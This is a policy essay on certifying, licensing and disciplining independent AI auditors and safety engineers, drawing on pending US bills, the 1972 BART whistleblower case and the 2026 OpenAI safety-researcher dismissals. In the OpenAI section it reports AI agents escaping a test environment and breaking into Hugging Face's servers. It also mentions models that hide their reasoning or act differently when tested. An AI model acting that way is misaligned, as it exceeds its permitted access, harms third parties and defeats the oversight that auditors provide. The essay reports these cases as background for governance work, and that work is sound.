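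Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce first issue a temporary order, which courts could usually review only after a final order. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, but the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

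The June draft from Congress did include licences, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

The case for a licence is much the same as the one Parnas made for software engineers. A regulator can check people's competence in advance and remove those who prove unfit. The main drawbacks are delay and political control. Officials would need months to write the rules and assess applicants, and a government hostile to AI regulation could license too few evaluators or remove those who criticised a favoured company. Developers also have a commercial interest in whether evaluators need a licence, because it would limit whom they could hire.

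In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading developers (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). METR's team already works this way at Anthropic by agreement. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months could become reluctant to criticise it. If the law required such placements, it would matter even more who chose the evaluators and who could remove them.

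David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The risk of such capture would be greater if developers could choose their own evaluators.

### An auditor who signs without doing the tests

Suppose a lead auditor reports that her team checked 40 of a developer's safety tests against the original logs and found no problems, but nobody opened the logs. A junior colleague then tells the authorities.

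| | Who could act under the audit rules | What the auditor or her firm could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody, against the auditor | Nothing under the audit law |
| June draft | The director of the federal centre | The firm's licence, temporarily or for good |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The Under Secretary | The firm's licence |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Nobody, against the auditor | Nothing under the bill |

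In Illinois, the Attorney General could sue the developer for failing to get an independent audit, even if the auditor had deceived it. The developer could sue the auditor for breach of contract, and prosecutors might be able to charge her under general fraud laws. If she were also an accountant, the state board could take away her accounting licence. Otherwise she could keep auditing AI companies, as long as one of them claimed she had "demonstrated competence". SB 315 would probably protect the junior colleague, because it also forbids employers to retaliate against staff who report violations in good faith.

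Under the June draft, the director could demand the supporting records, which the IVO must keep for at least five years, and could order another audit to check the findings. Knowingly misrepresenting the work would break the IVO's obligations, so the firm would lose its licence even if its managers did not know about the false report. Its other clients would then need a new IVO. The lead auditor could seek work at a competitor unless prosecutors charged her. Lying to a federal agency carries up to five years in prison, and the IVO would have sent her report directly to the government.

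The result would be similar for an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, but the firm might keep working until the case ended because the bill grants no express power to suspend it. If she had signed the yearly compliance audit instead, there would be no licence to revoke. The bill's ban on misrepresentation covers only IVOs, and its fines for false reports cover only developers.

An auditor could face a greater risk of lawsuits in Illinois than under the federal texts. Both federal texts protect a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost only property could not sue the IVO. Congress would borrow this standard from a law that protects makers of emergency medical products, and the June draft still contained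 a stray reference to a "covered countermeasure". SB 315 gives auditors no such immunity, though it doesn't create a new right to sue them either.

Immunity might encourage insurers and small evaluators to enter the market. But it also makes the risk of losing a licence the main deterrent against careless work, so the FRONTIER Act's weak disciplinary powers matter more.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

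The FRONTIER Act made little visible progress after July. In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Roll Call reported that Congress had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

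The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the bill will lapse and sponsors would have to introduce it again. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's midterm elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, states could no longer enforce laws that place new obligations on developers regarding outside audits of catastrophic risk. That would probably end Illinois's audit requirement and replace it with a nearly identical federal one. California's registry might survive, because its rules apply to auditors, not developers.

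## Engineers and safety researchers dismissed by their employers

A safety engineer who warns an outsider about her employer's system may be doing her professional duty while breaking her contract. San Francisco's BART railway fired three engineers in 1972 after they took their concerns to one of its directors. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. A body that certified such people would have to decide whether a dismissal pointed to misconduct, and its code of conduct would need to specify in advance whom they could warn.

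### Three engineers warn a BART director

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was a new commuter railway whose trains were to run at up to 80 miles an hour under automatic control. Westinghouse had the contract to build the control system. As Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Hjortsvang, a BART systems engineer, spent ten months with Westinghouse's computer group and came to doubt that the system would work. From 1969 he sent his superiors five memos, and in one he predicted that in full operation a failure would stop a train every three and a half hours on average.

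Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, raised similar concerns and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, told his managers that nobody was properly supervising the installation and testing of the equipment. They did nothing.

In November 1971 the three engineers spoke in confidence to Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors. According to Friedlander, who covered the railway for IEEE's magazine, Hjortsvang saw this as a last attempt to get management's attention and thought the worst that could happen was that Helix would go public. Helix told the press, and in late February 1972 the board backed management, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Managers then worked out who had spoken to Helix, and in early March BART fired all three without giving written reasons.

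Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused the engineers of disloyalty. Unger sympathised with the engineers, and his account largely lacks management's side because BART refused to explain the dismissals to anyone, including him.

### The Fremont crash and the settlement

BART carried its first passengers on 11 September 1972. Three weeks later, a short circuit corrupted a speed command and a train accelerated when it should have slowed down. It overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people.

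There is no sign that the engineers had predicted that particular fault. The independent reviews are better evidence that they were right. A study for the state legislature, a panel of three distinguished engineers and several other investigations broadly confirmed their criticisms. But a certification body judging the case in March 1972, before these reviews, would have had only some memos, a board vote against the engineers and an employer that would not discuss them.

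The three sued BART for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, filed a brief advising the court on the principle at stake without taking a position on the facts. IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unstated term that she will protect public safety, so an employer that fired her for honestly trying to do so would break the contract.

BART soon offered to settle, reportedly for $75,000. The engineers were short of money and unsure of winning, so they accepted, and the court never ruled on the argument. They had also weakened their case by falsely denying to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. Unger later wrote in the encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* that they needed one to two years to get their careers back on track.

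### Professional bodies that tried to help

Bruder was a licensed engineer, and before the dismissals he had phoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers for support. The president asked the local chapter to look into BART, and the chapter largely agreed with the three engineers. In November 1972, some of the society's officers, including the president, charged the chapter with unethical behaviour under a rule against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. Soon afterwards the society stopped pursuing the case, apparently because of pressure from members who worked for the firms building BART.

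Roy Anderson, who had helped with the chapter's investigation, asked whether engineering societies could protect members who spoke up for public safety. In *Ethical professionals without support*, Anderson (1974) answered that they "probably" could not.

From 1978, members of IEEE could ask IEEE's Member Conduct Committee for help if their employers had punished them for following the organization's ethical principles. The same committee enforced the code of ethics, as Unger (2013) notes in *Review of Engineers for Change*. An engineer who was unsure whether she had broken the code could therefore be reluctant to ask the committee for advice.

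IEEE later also ran an ethics hotline, but closed it in about 1998. ETHW's *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism* is a memoir by Walter Elden, who served on the committee in the 1990s. He recalls a former IEEE president telling the committee that IEEE should not come between engineers and their employers on ethical matters. The committee's manual later kept it out of such conflicts. Elden blames members who favoured business interests, but he campaigned for the hotline and his account is one-sided.

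Even when the scheme was working, employers had already fired the engineers by the time IEEE supported them in its three main cases, including BART, according to ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*.

### OpenAI's account and the researchers' account

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he was the company's technical contact for the investigation. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

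OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three employees it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

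The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

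More details came out later in October. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the investigation began after a September article described a new OpenAI model with a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

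OpenAI reportedly found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically. This is consistent with either account, because people use the setting both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy. The setting may also have deleted the best evidence of what they said.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI replied. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and other outside assessors do not establish what its staff were free to say in September.

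### What a code could say about confidentiality

The law gives safety researchers limited protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, as saying that California generally protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

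Professional codes have often been vaguer than the law on this point. In the 1970s, the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) made public welfare "paramount" and required engineers to notify "the proper authority" of dangers. The BART engineers could argue that a director was a proper authority because the board governed the railway, but their managers evidently disagreed.

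A certification body could avoid that argument by naming the recipients and saying when a member must go to each. This is one possible version:

| Whom she tells about a serious danger | Protected in California, according to Bullock | What the code could say |
|---|---|---|
| Her managers, then the board | Generally yes | She must do this first, in writing, if there is time |
| A government agency | Generally yes | She must do this if the company does not act |
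| An outside evaluator | No | She may do this within the evaluator's agreement with the company |
| The press or the public | No | She may do this only if serious harm is close and nobody else will act |

The code requires the first two and only permits the last two. If it required a disclosure that the law did not protect, a member could be fired for making the disclosure or lose her certificate for refusing.

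The third row leaves open the hard case of an evaluator who has no agreement with the company, or whose agreement does not cover the danger she has found. Sending her to a government agency would be safest, but that helps only if the agency has staff who understand the problem. If no agency has such staff, the code could let her describe the danger to another evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential, though she would be taking a legal risk.

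She should also reveal no more than the warning requires. For example, she could say that nobody was monitoring a dangerous test without describing how the model was built. Agreements between developers and evaluators should state what staff may tell the evaluator and through which channel. If such a rule covered Korbak's exchanges with METR, a panel could check whether he followed it instead of guessing what "the way he communicated" meant.

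### What evidence a panel could obtain

The employer usually holds the policies, access logs and work messages, and a private certification body cannot force it to hand them over. Even a state may struggle to obtain such records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These allegations concern security incidents rather than the dismissals, but a certifier without subpoena power could hardly expect to get more.

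The messages that would clear an accused person may contain company secrets, and showing them to a panel could be a further breach of her contract.

An employer that brings a complaint against a dismissed employee should have to supply its evidence and the policy it relies on, and let her use confidential material in her defence. The panel could hear the confidential material in private and appoint an expert, bound to secrecy, to read the most sensitive documents. If the employer refused, the panel should drop the complaint. The panel could also ask the people who received the information what they had been told. It should not treat her refusal to hand over a personal phone as proof of guilt, since most of what is on it will have nothing to do with the case.

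### Whether a dismissal should count against her

A dismissal shows that the employer no longer wanted the person. The employer might have had a good reason, but BART gave the three engineers it fired no written reason. If a certificate had lapsed automatically when its holder was fired, they would have lost theirs seven months before the Fremont crash. The panel should investigate the person's conduct and give the dismissal no weight.

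An employer can also have more than one motive for a dismissal. In 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to the commentary *OpenAI #8*, he also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo about security. If his account is true, the alleged leak and the memo both contributed to his firing.

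An employee of the American railway BNSF said it had fired him for performing an air-brake safety test, and BNSF conceded that his refusal to stop the test had contributed to its decision. A federal appeal court held that BNSF could not win the case merely because that contribution was small. Under American rail-safety law, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway, according to LCW's *FRSA's Clear and Convincing Standard*. A certification body does not have to decide whether a dismissal was lawful, but it could apply the same test when an employer asks it to rely on the findings of an internal investigation that began after a safety warning.

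### Complaints that silence staff and certificates that excuse leaks

A safety engineer whose employer can threaten her certificate as well as her job may keep quiet about a danger, even if a complaint against her would fail. The charge against the California chapter shows that people will use an ethics code this way. A licence doesn't prevent retaliation. *Judges Versus Engineers* (Unger, 2003) describes David Monts, a licensed electrical engineer whose employer fired him for exposing safety risks and code violations ordered by senior managers.

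A certification body could reduce the threat by rejecting weak complaints early and keeping the rest confidential until it had fair grounds to proceed. It could also discipline certified managers who punish staff for a warning the code allows. The employer's side would then also face a risk, though many managers would not be certified.

The opposite danger is that a certified person calls any leak a safety warning. A leak may help a competitor by revealing a model's design, or an attacker by revealing its weaknesses, so good intentions should not be a complete defence. A panel should ask whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe the danger was serious, whether the recipient could do anything about it, and whether the person left out details the recipient didn't need. Someone who sends a friend a whole design file because one page worries her would fail this test, even if her concern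 about that page was justified.

The BART engineers would probably pass, since they went to a director after their managers had ignored them. Their false denial is harder to excuse, because other people rely on a safety engineer's word. A panel could accept the warning and still reprimand them for lying. The code could make such lies less tempting by letting members decline to tell an employer whether they had made a report.

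Many of these disputes are about what an employee shared and how she shared it, so advice is most useful before she shares anything. A certification body could revive IEEE's idea of a hotline, with advisers who are separate from its disciplinary staff and keep calls confidential. A caller could describe her problem in general terms and learn whom to tell and what to leave out. If she later faced a complaint, a dated note of the call would be evidence that she had taken care.

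## How a certification body could be structured and paid for

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will have to judge who is competent, because current certificates are poor evidence that someone can test a dangerous model. Several groups have published designs for an institution that could provide better evidence.

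### Specialist certificates and an auditor of auditors

Two of the eight recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, would create ways to approve auditors and hold them to account. One, which the paper calls an accreditation programme, would certify individual auditors and could also approve firms. Every auditor would start with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended). A firm could qualify through its certified staff and its quality control, and governments could require approved firms when they buy AI.

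Experts without a certificate could still join an audit in a limited role. For example, a virologist who has never studied auditing might check whether a model's answers would help someone make a dangerous virus, and a certified auditor would decide what her finding means for the audit. This makes good use of scarce knowledge, provided the certified auditor is responsible for the virologist's work, as Missouri's engineers were for their assistants' work.

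The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could fine auditors or revoke their standing. Its inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would be a tougher check than the PCAOB's, whose inspectors mostly read the first auditor's records, but the developer would have to give another team access and keep the version of the model that was first audited.

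Congress or another legislature would have to create this body, which could take years. In the meantime, Brundage and his co-authors want developers, insurers, investors and philanthropists to fund public reports on the supply and quality of auditors. One measure they propose is whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A certification body would need to know this before it wrote an exam, because examiners cannot fairly fail a candidate for disagreeing with experienced auditors if those auditors often disagree with each other.

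### The evaluation clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit audit firms, pay for their work and assign them to developers. Developers would choose whether to join and pay the fee. Like the factories in the Gujarat experiment, those that joined could no longer pick a lenient auditor.

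The voluntary fee is a weakness because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out of the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would work much better if insurers or government buyers refused to deal with developers that hadn't joined.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes compulsory payments into a fund for audits. Audit firms would bid for each job by submitting a plan, and an allocation committee would check their skills, security and staffing before comparing prices. The developer could object to a firm that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating audits, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto its use. Two of the four authors work for Humane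 Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could gain business from such a fund.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

| | Whom it would approve | Who would run it | Who would pay for audits | Who would choose the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | People and firms | A non-profit under government oversight | Left open | Left open |
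| Federation of American Scientists | Audit firms | A federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse |
| Kalkar and colleagues | People and firms, through separate bodies | Public or private bodies | Developers, by law | An allocation committee |
| Anthropic | Evaluators, possibly by licence | A government agency | Government or a pooled fund, among other options | Possibly the agency, at random |

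An allocation committee could also use a random draw, limited to firms with the right speciality.

### Why professions separate rule-writing, examining and discipline

An examiner may be reluctant to admit that a candidate she passed was incompetent. A committee that wrote a poor standard may blame an auditor for a failure that the standard caused. An investigator who has spent months building a case is likely to believe in it, so someone else should judge it, as a separate tribunal did in the Hyatt case.

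Money is another reason. A body that lives on exam and membership fees earns more if it passes many people and expels few.

Kalkar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to institutions. One body would write standards, another would certify individuals, and a third would approve and discipline firms. The administrator of the audit fund would sit inside the third body but have its own governors. The federal clearinghouse would instead handle approval, money and assignments together. An auditor who offended its managers could lose her standing and all her work at once, so separate governors seem worth having.

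Separation also makes it harder for examiners to learn from disciplinary cases, and a small profession may not have enough people to staff several institutions. The PCAOB, which the SEC oversees, writes standards, inspects firms and disciplines auditors under one board. One body could be enough for a few thousand certified people if nobody sat on more than one of its committees and the audit fund stayed separate.

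### People or firms, and how many certificates

Certifying only people or only firms makes discipline easy to evade. Kalkar and colleagues link the two kinds of certification by making a firm's standing depend on whether its staff hold current certificates. If the body revoked a lead auditor's certificate, her firm would have to replace her or stop doing the kind of audit she led.

They would also limit each firm's approval to particular kinds of work, so that a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors could not automatically test a company's AI for hacking ability. It makes sense to limit individuals' certification in the same way. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's work.

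But a body could easily create too many certificates. If auditors, safety engineers and reviewers each had their own version of six specialist exams, there would be 18 exams. With 600 candidates a year, each exam would average only 33, which is below the threshold of 50 that put the American software engineering exam under review.

A common basic exam would avoid much of this problem. Candidates would then do one practical task for their role, such as planning an audit, containing a risky test or finding the gap in a risk report. Specialist endorsements could be the same for all three roles. The body would have to define the roles itself, because the field often hasn't. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that over half the documents did not specify a role for the auditor.

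Passing an exam also doesn't prove that someone will be careful at work. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test cases into an analyst's ordinary work without identifying them, and Kalkar et al. suggest doing the same for AI evaluators. A developer would have to help by planting a known fault in a system or its records. The certification body could then see how evaluators behave when they don't know that anyone is checking.

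### State agency, private body or hybrid

A state agency can restrict some work to certified people and compel witnesses to give evidence. A private body normally can't do either, but it can pay experts more than a government salary and may be able to change its rules faster. ABET, for example, is a private non-profit that has long accredited American engineering and computing degrees, using expert reviewers, published criteria and formal appeals.

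In a recent memo, the Federation of American Scientists argues against relying on a federal agency alone, because it expects two Supreme Court decisions to erode agencies' neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. The Federation therefore proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight.

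A hybrid such as the PCAOB combines legal powers with private-sector pay, but the SEC's overhaul of the PCAOB showed that a hybrid is also exposed to politics. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls the body. This would help, though governments might be slow to agree on appointments, and few legislatures would readily give foreign appointees power over who may work in their country.

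A sensible order would be to start with a private body and add legal powers later. The private body could test its exams and publish its first decisions while legislators decided which audits to reserve for certified professionals.

### The dentists' case and who may sit on the board

Practitioners know the work best, but they also gain if a certification board keeps competitors out. North Carolina's state dental board had eight members: six dentists, a dental hygienist and a consumer, according to Faegre Drinker (2015). The board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to teeth-whitening businesses run by non-dentists and to the makers of their products, according to Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)*.

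The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the board. The board argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was a state agency. *Opinion analysis* (Fraser, 2015) explains that American states may pass laws that restrict competition, so some of their actions are immune. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by people active in the market has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

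Boards in other professions had to check how the ruling affected them. *Agenda Item 20* (2016), a set of papers for a Californian licensing board, includes the ruling along with an opinion by the state's Attorney General and guidance from FTC staff. The FTC staff warn that practitioners can control a board without holding a majority of its seats, for example through a veto.

If a state board run by practising AI auditors ordered an uncertified tester to stop work, the tester could sue under antitrust law. The board would have no immunity unless a state official had properly reviewed the order. Without immunity, the board could still win by showing that the order was lawful, but the cost of a lawsuit might deter it from acting at all.

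A private certifier normally has no such immunity. Its risk is lower while uncertified people can still work, but would rise if the leading developers all agreed to hire only certified auditors.

Both kinds of body would be safer with a majority of outsiders on the board. Brundage and colleagues want significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a small body to judge who really controls advanced AI, and its mix of members would also suit a certifier. They would come from AI safety research, institutional investment, law or supervision, a sector that uses AI, and public health or another field with mature accountability.

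Balancing members' opinions is harder than balancing their jobs. Critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has devoted much attention to catastrophic risks from AI (Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about risk. Excluding people for their beliefs would be unfair and would remove many of the experts. The body could instead recruit members with different views and give written reasons for its decisions, so outsiders could check whether the evidence supported those decisions.

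### Fees, levies and public money

Candidates' fees are the simplest source of income. IEEE charges new lead assessors for its AI ethics certificate $999 a year. Much higher fees would keep out academics and staff of small non-profits.

A levy on AI developers can raise more money. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their medicines, but the government still decides whether each medicine is safe. The levy could follow this model if the law fixed the rate and gave the companies no say in how the certification body spent the money.

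Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta created a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, and initially put in $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company for further funding. *Who Can Say No?* proposes securing two years' funding before publishing the first judgement, as a partial remedy.

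Competitors that pool money may also raise antitrust concerns. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that an independent non-profit should run any common fund, partly for this reason.

Public money would reduce dependence on the industry but expose the body to budget cuts. A mix of fees and a compulsory levy, with a public grant for the first two years, seems the most stable.

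### Recognition in other states and countries

American states are already creating separate schemes. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a pilot with up to five IVOs, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. They say Virginia's law lets a commission study whether IVOs are feasible, a much smaller step than the licensing scheme LegiList describes.

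An auditor might therefore need several approvals to audit a single model used worldwide. Europe also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of models that could pose systemic risks must give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Britain's consortium is considering how to make its standards compatible with those of other countries.

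Certification bodies could accept each other's basic exam and add a short test on local law. They should also share disciplinary decisions to avoid delays like the ten months Colorado took to suspend the Hyatt engineers after Missouri revoked their licences. A revocation in one place could trigger a temporary suspension elsewhere, followed by a quick local review to check whether the original decision was fair.

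### An illustrative body for 3,000 people

This invented example gives a rough idea of the size and cost of a certification body. Suppose it certifies 1,000 auditors, 1,500 safety engineers and 500 reviewers.

The certification body's nine-member board has three practitioners, one from each role, and six outsiders. Separate committees write the standards, set the exams and investigate complaints. A pool of about 30 people supplies the hearing panels, and a few others hear appeals. Practitioners can form a majority on the standards committee, where their knowledge matters most, because the board must approve the standards.

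Each employee works 1,500 productive hours a year. The staff figures for work without an hourly estimate are guesses.

| Work | Assumed amount each year | Hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining candidates | 600 candidates, 12 hours each | 7,200 | 5 |
| Writing new exam tasks | A new set every six months | – | 3 |
| Rechecking audits | 60 of 600 audits, 150 hours each | 9,000 | 6 |
| Investigating complaints | 75 cases | 8,900 | 6 |
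| Register, renewals and confidential advice | 1,000 renewals | – | 4 |
| Supporting the standards committee | – | – | 3 |
| Management, finance and security | – | – | 7 |
| Total | | | 34 |

Of the 75 cases, 60 come from complaints against 2 per cent of certificate holders and 15 from rechecks. Suppose the body closes 40 cases after ten hours' work each, settles 25 after 100 hours each and takes ten to a full hearing at 600 hours each. The total is 8,900 hours.

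| Spending | $ million | Income | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 staff at $250,000 each, including overheads | 8.5 | Annual fees of $1,000 from 3,000 people | 3.0 |
| Computing and secure rooms | 1.5 | Exam fees of $1,500 from 600 candidates | 0.9 |
| Panels, experts and lawyers for ten hearings | 1.0 | Levy on developers | 8.1 |
| Board and committees | 0.5 | | |
| Legal reserve | 0.5 | | |
| Total | 12.0 | Total | 12.0 |

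Without the levy, each certificate holder would have to pay about $4,000 a year. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the levy equally, each would pay $1.35 million. That is less than 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion.

The $12 million estimate may be too low, judging by the PCAOB's budget. Its 2026 budget of $362.1 million, divided by an expected staff of 817, comes to about $443,000 per employee. At that rate, 34 staff would cost $15.1 million, about a quarter more than the estimate. Neither total seems extravagant compared with Meta's initial funding for its Oversight Board, which averaged nearly $22 million a year.

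The number and length of cases are the least certain assumptions. If the number of cases doubled, the body would need six more investigators and another $1 million for hearings, adding $2.5 million in all. A single long case could also push the body over budget. The tribunal in the Hyatt case heard 27 days of evidence. Two employees attending for eight hours a day would use 432 of the assumed 600 hours, not counting preparation.

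### Capture by large developers

In this example, developers supply two-thirds of the body's money, employ half the people it certifies, hold the evidence it needs and could offer its staff better-paid jobs. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, says developers should not own or govern the evaluators who work inside them. The same rule should apply to the body that certifies those evaluators. A compulsory levy would stop developers from threatening to withdraw their money, but would not remove their other influence.

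The danger is greater because, under the White House accord, developers will choose auditors before any certification body of this kind exists. Those auditors will be the obvious people to write its standards, and they may write standards that match what they already do. The body could limit this by paying academics and small organisations to take part, and by making the first auditors pass the same exam as everyone else within two years. If it permanently exempted them because of their experience, it might certify the auditors developers chose without ever testing them.

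### Too few experts

A new certificate could slow down audits by taking experts away from them. In the example, examining and rechecking take 16,200 hours a year, the equivalent of about 11 full-time experts. If only 300 people could evaluate the most advanced models, this work would take less than 4 per cent of their time, even if they did all of it. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend finding out who is competent.

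A bigger worry is that good evaluators won't apply. The limited role for uncertified specialists would help. Brundage and his co-authors also suggest training graduate students and other academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. The body could certify people quickly in one speciality and let them add others later, but it should not lower the pass mark to fill vacancies.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Shea Brown, who runs an AI assurance firm, as saying that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the field's infrastructure. His firm could benefit from accreditation, but if he is right, some of the few available experts are losing work to less competent competitors, and certification would help clients find those experts.

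### Standards that age too quickly

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. By Kalkar and her co-authors' count, leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a detailed list of required tests could soon be out of date. Auditors might keep running those tests to protect their certificates, even after the tests stopped revealing anything. But if the standards are very loose, a developer can look for an auditor who interprets them generously.

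Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change. For example, a standard could permanently require auditors to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Separate guidance with an expiry date could list the current ways to check. Fathom similarly wants standards to set a minimum that leaves room for more thorough work.

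This answers part of the objection, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. For some dangers, there may be no good method to put in the guidance. Kalkar and her co-authors would require auditors to disclose when this is the case, and would accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. An exam could test the same honesty by including a question that the evidence cannot settle and failing candidates who claim to have settled it.

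## Grounds for revocation and how a case would be decided

A certification body needs written grounds for revocation, a fair way to test accusations, and penalties in proportion to the fault. American law offers models for all three. But financial auditors have written standards that a panel can apply, and AI auditors mostly don't, so a panel would find it much easier to judge whether an AI auditor was dishonest than whether she was incompetent.

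### What a panel would have to prove

One possible scheme would match grounds, evidence and penalties like this:

| Ground | What the panel must find | Typical evidence | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A careful auditor could have made the same choice | Working papers, guidance available at the time | None, but she corrects the report |
| Negligence | She took less care than a competent auditor would | Working papers, expert opinion | Warning or retraining |
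| Gross negligence | She ignored an obvious danger or skipped an essential check | Warnings she received, approvals without checks | Suspension or revocation |
| Repeated negligence | Several lapses together show that she is not competent | Rechecks of a sample of her audits | Suspension with retraining, then revocation |
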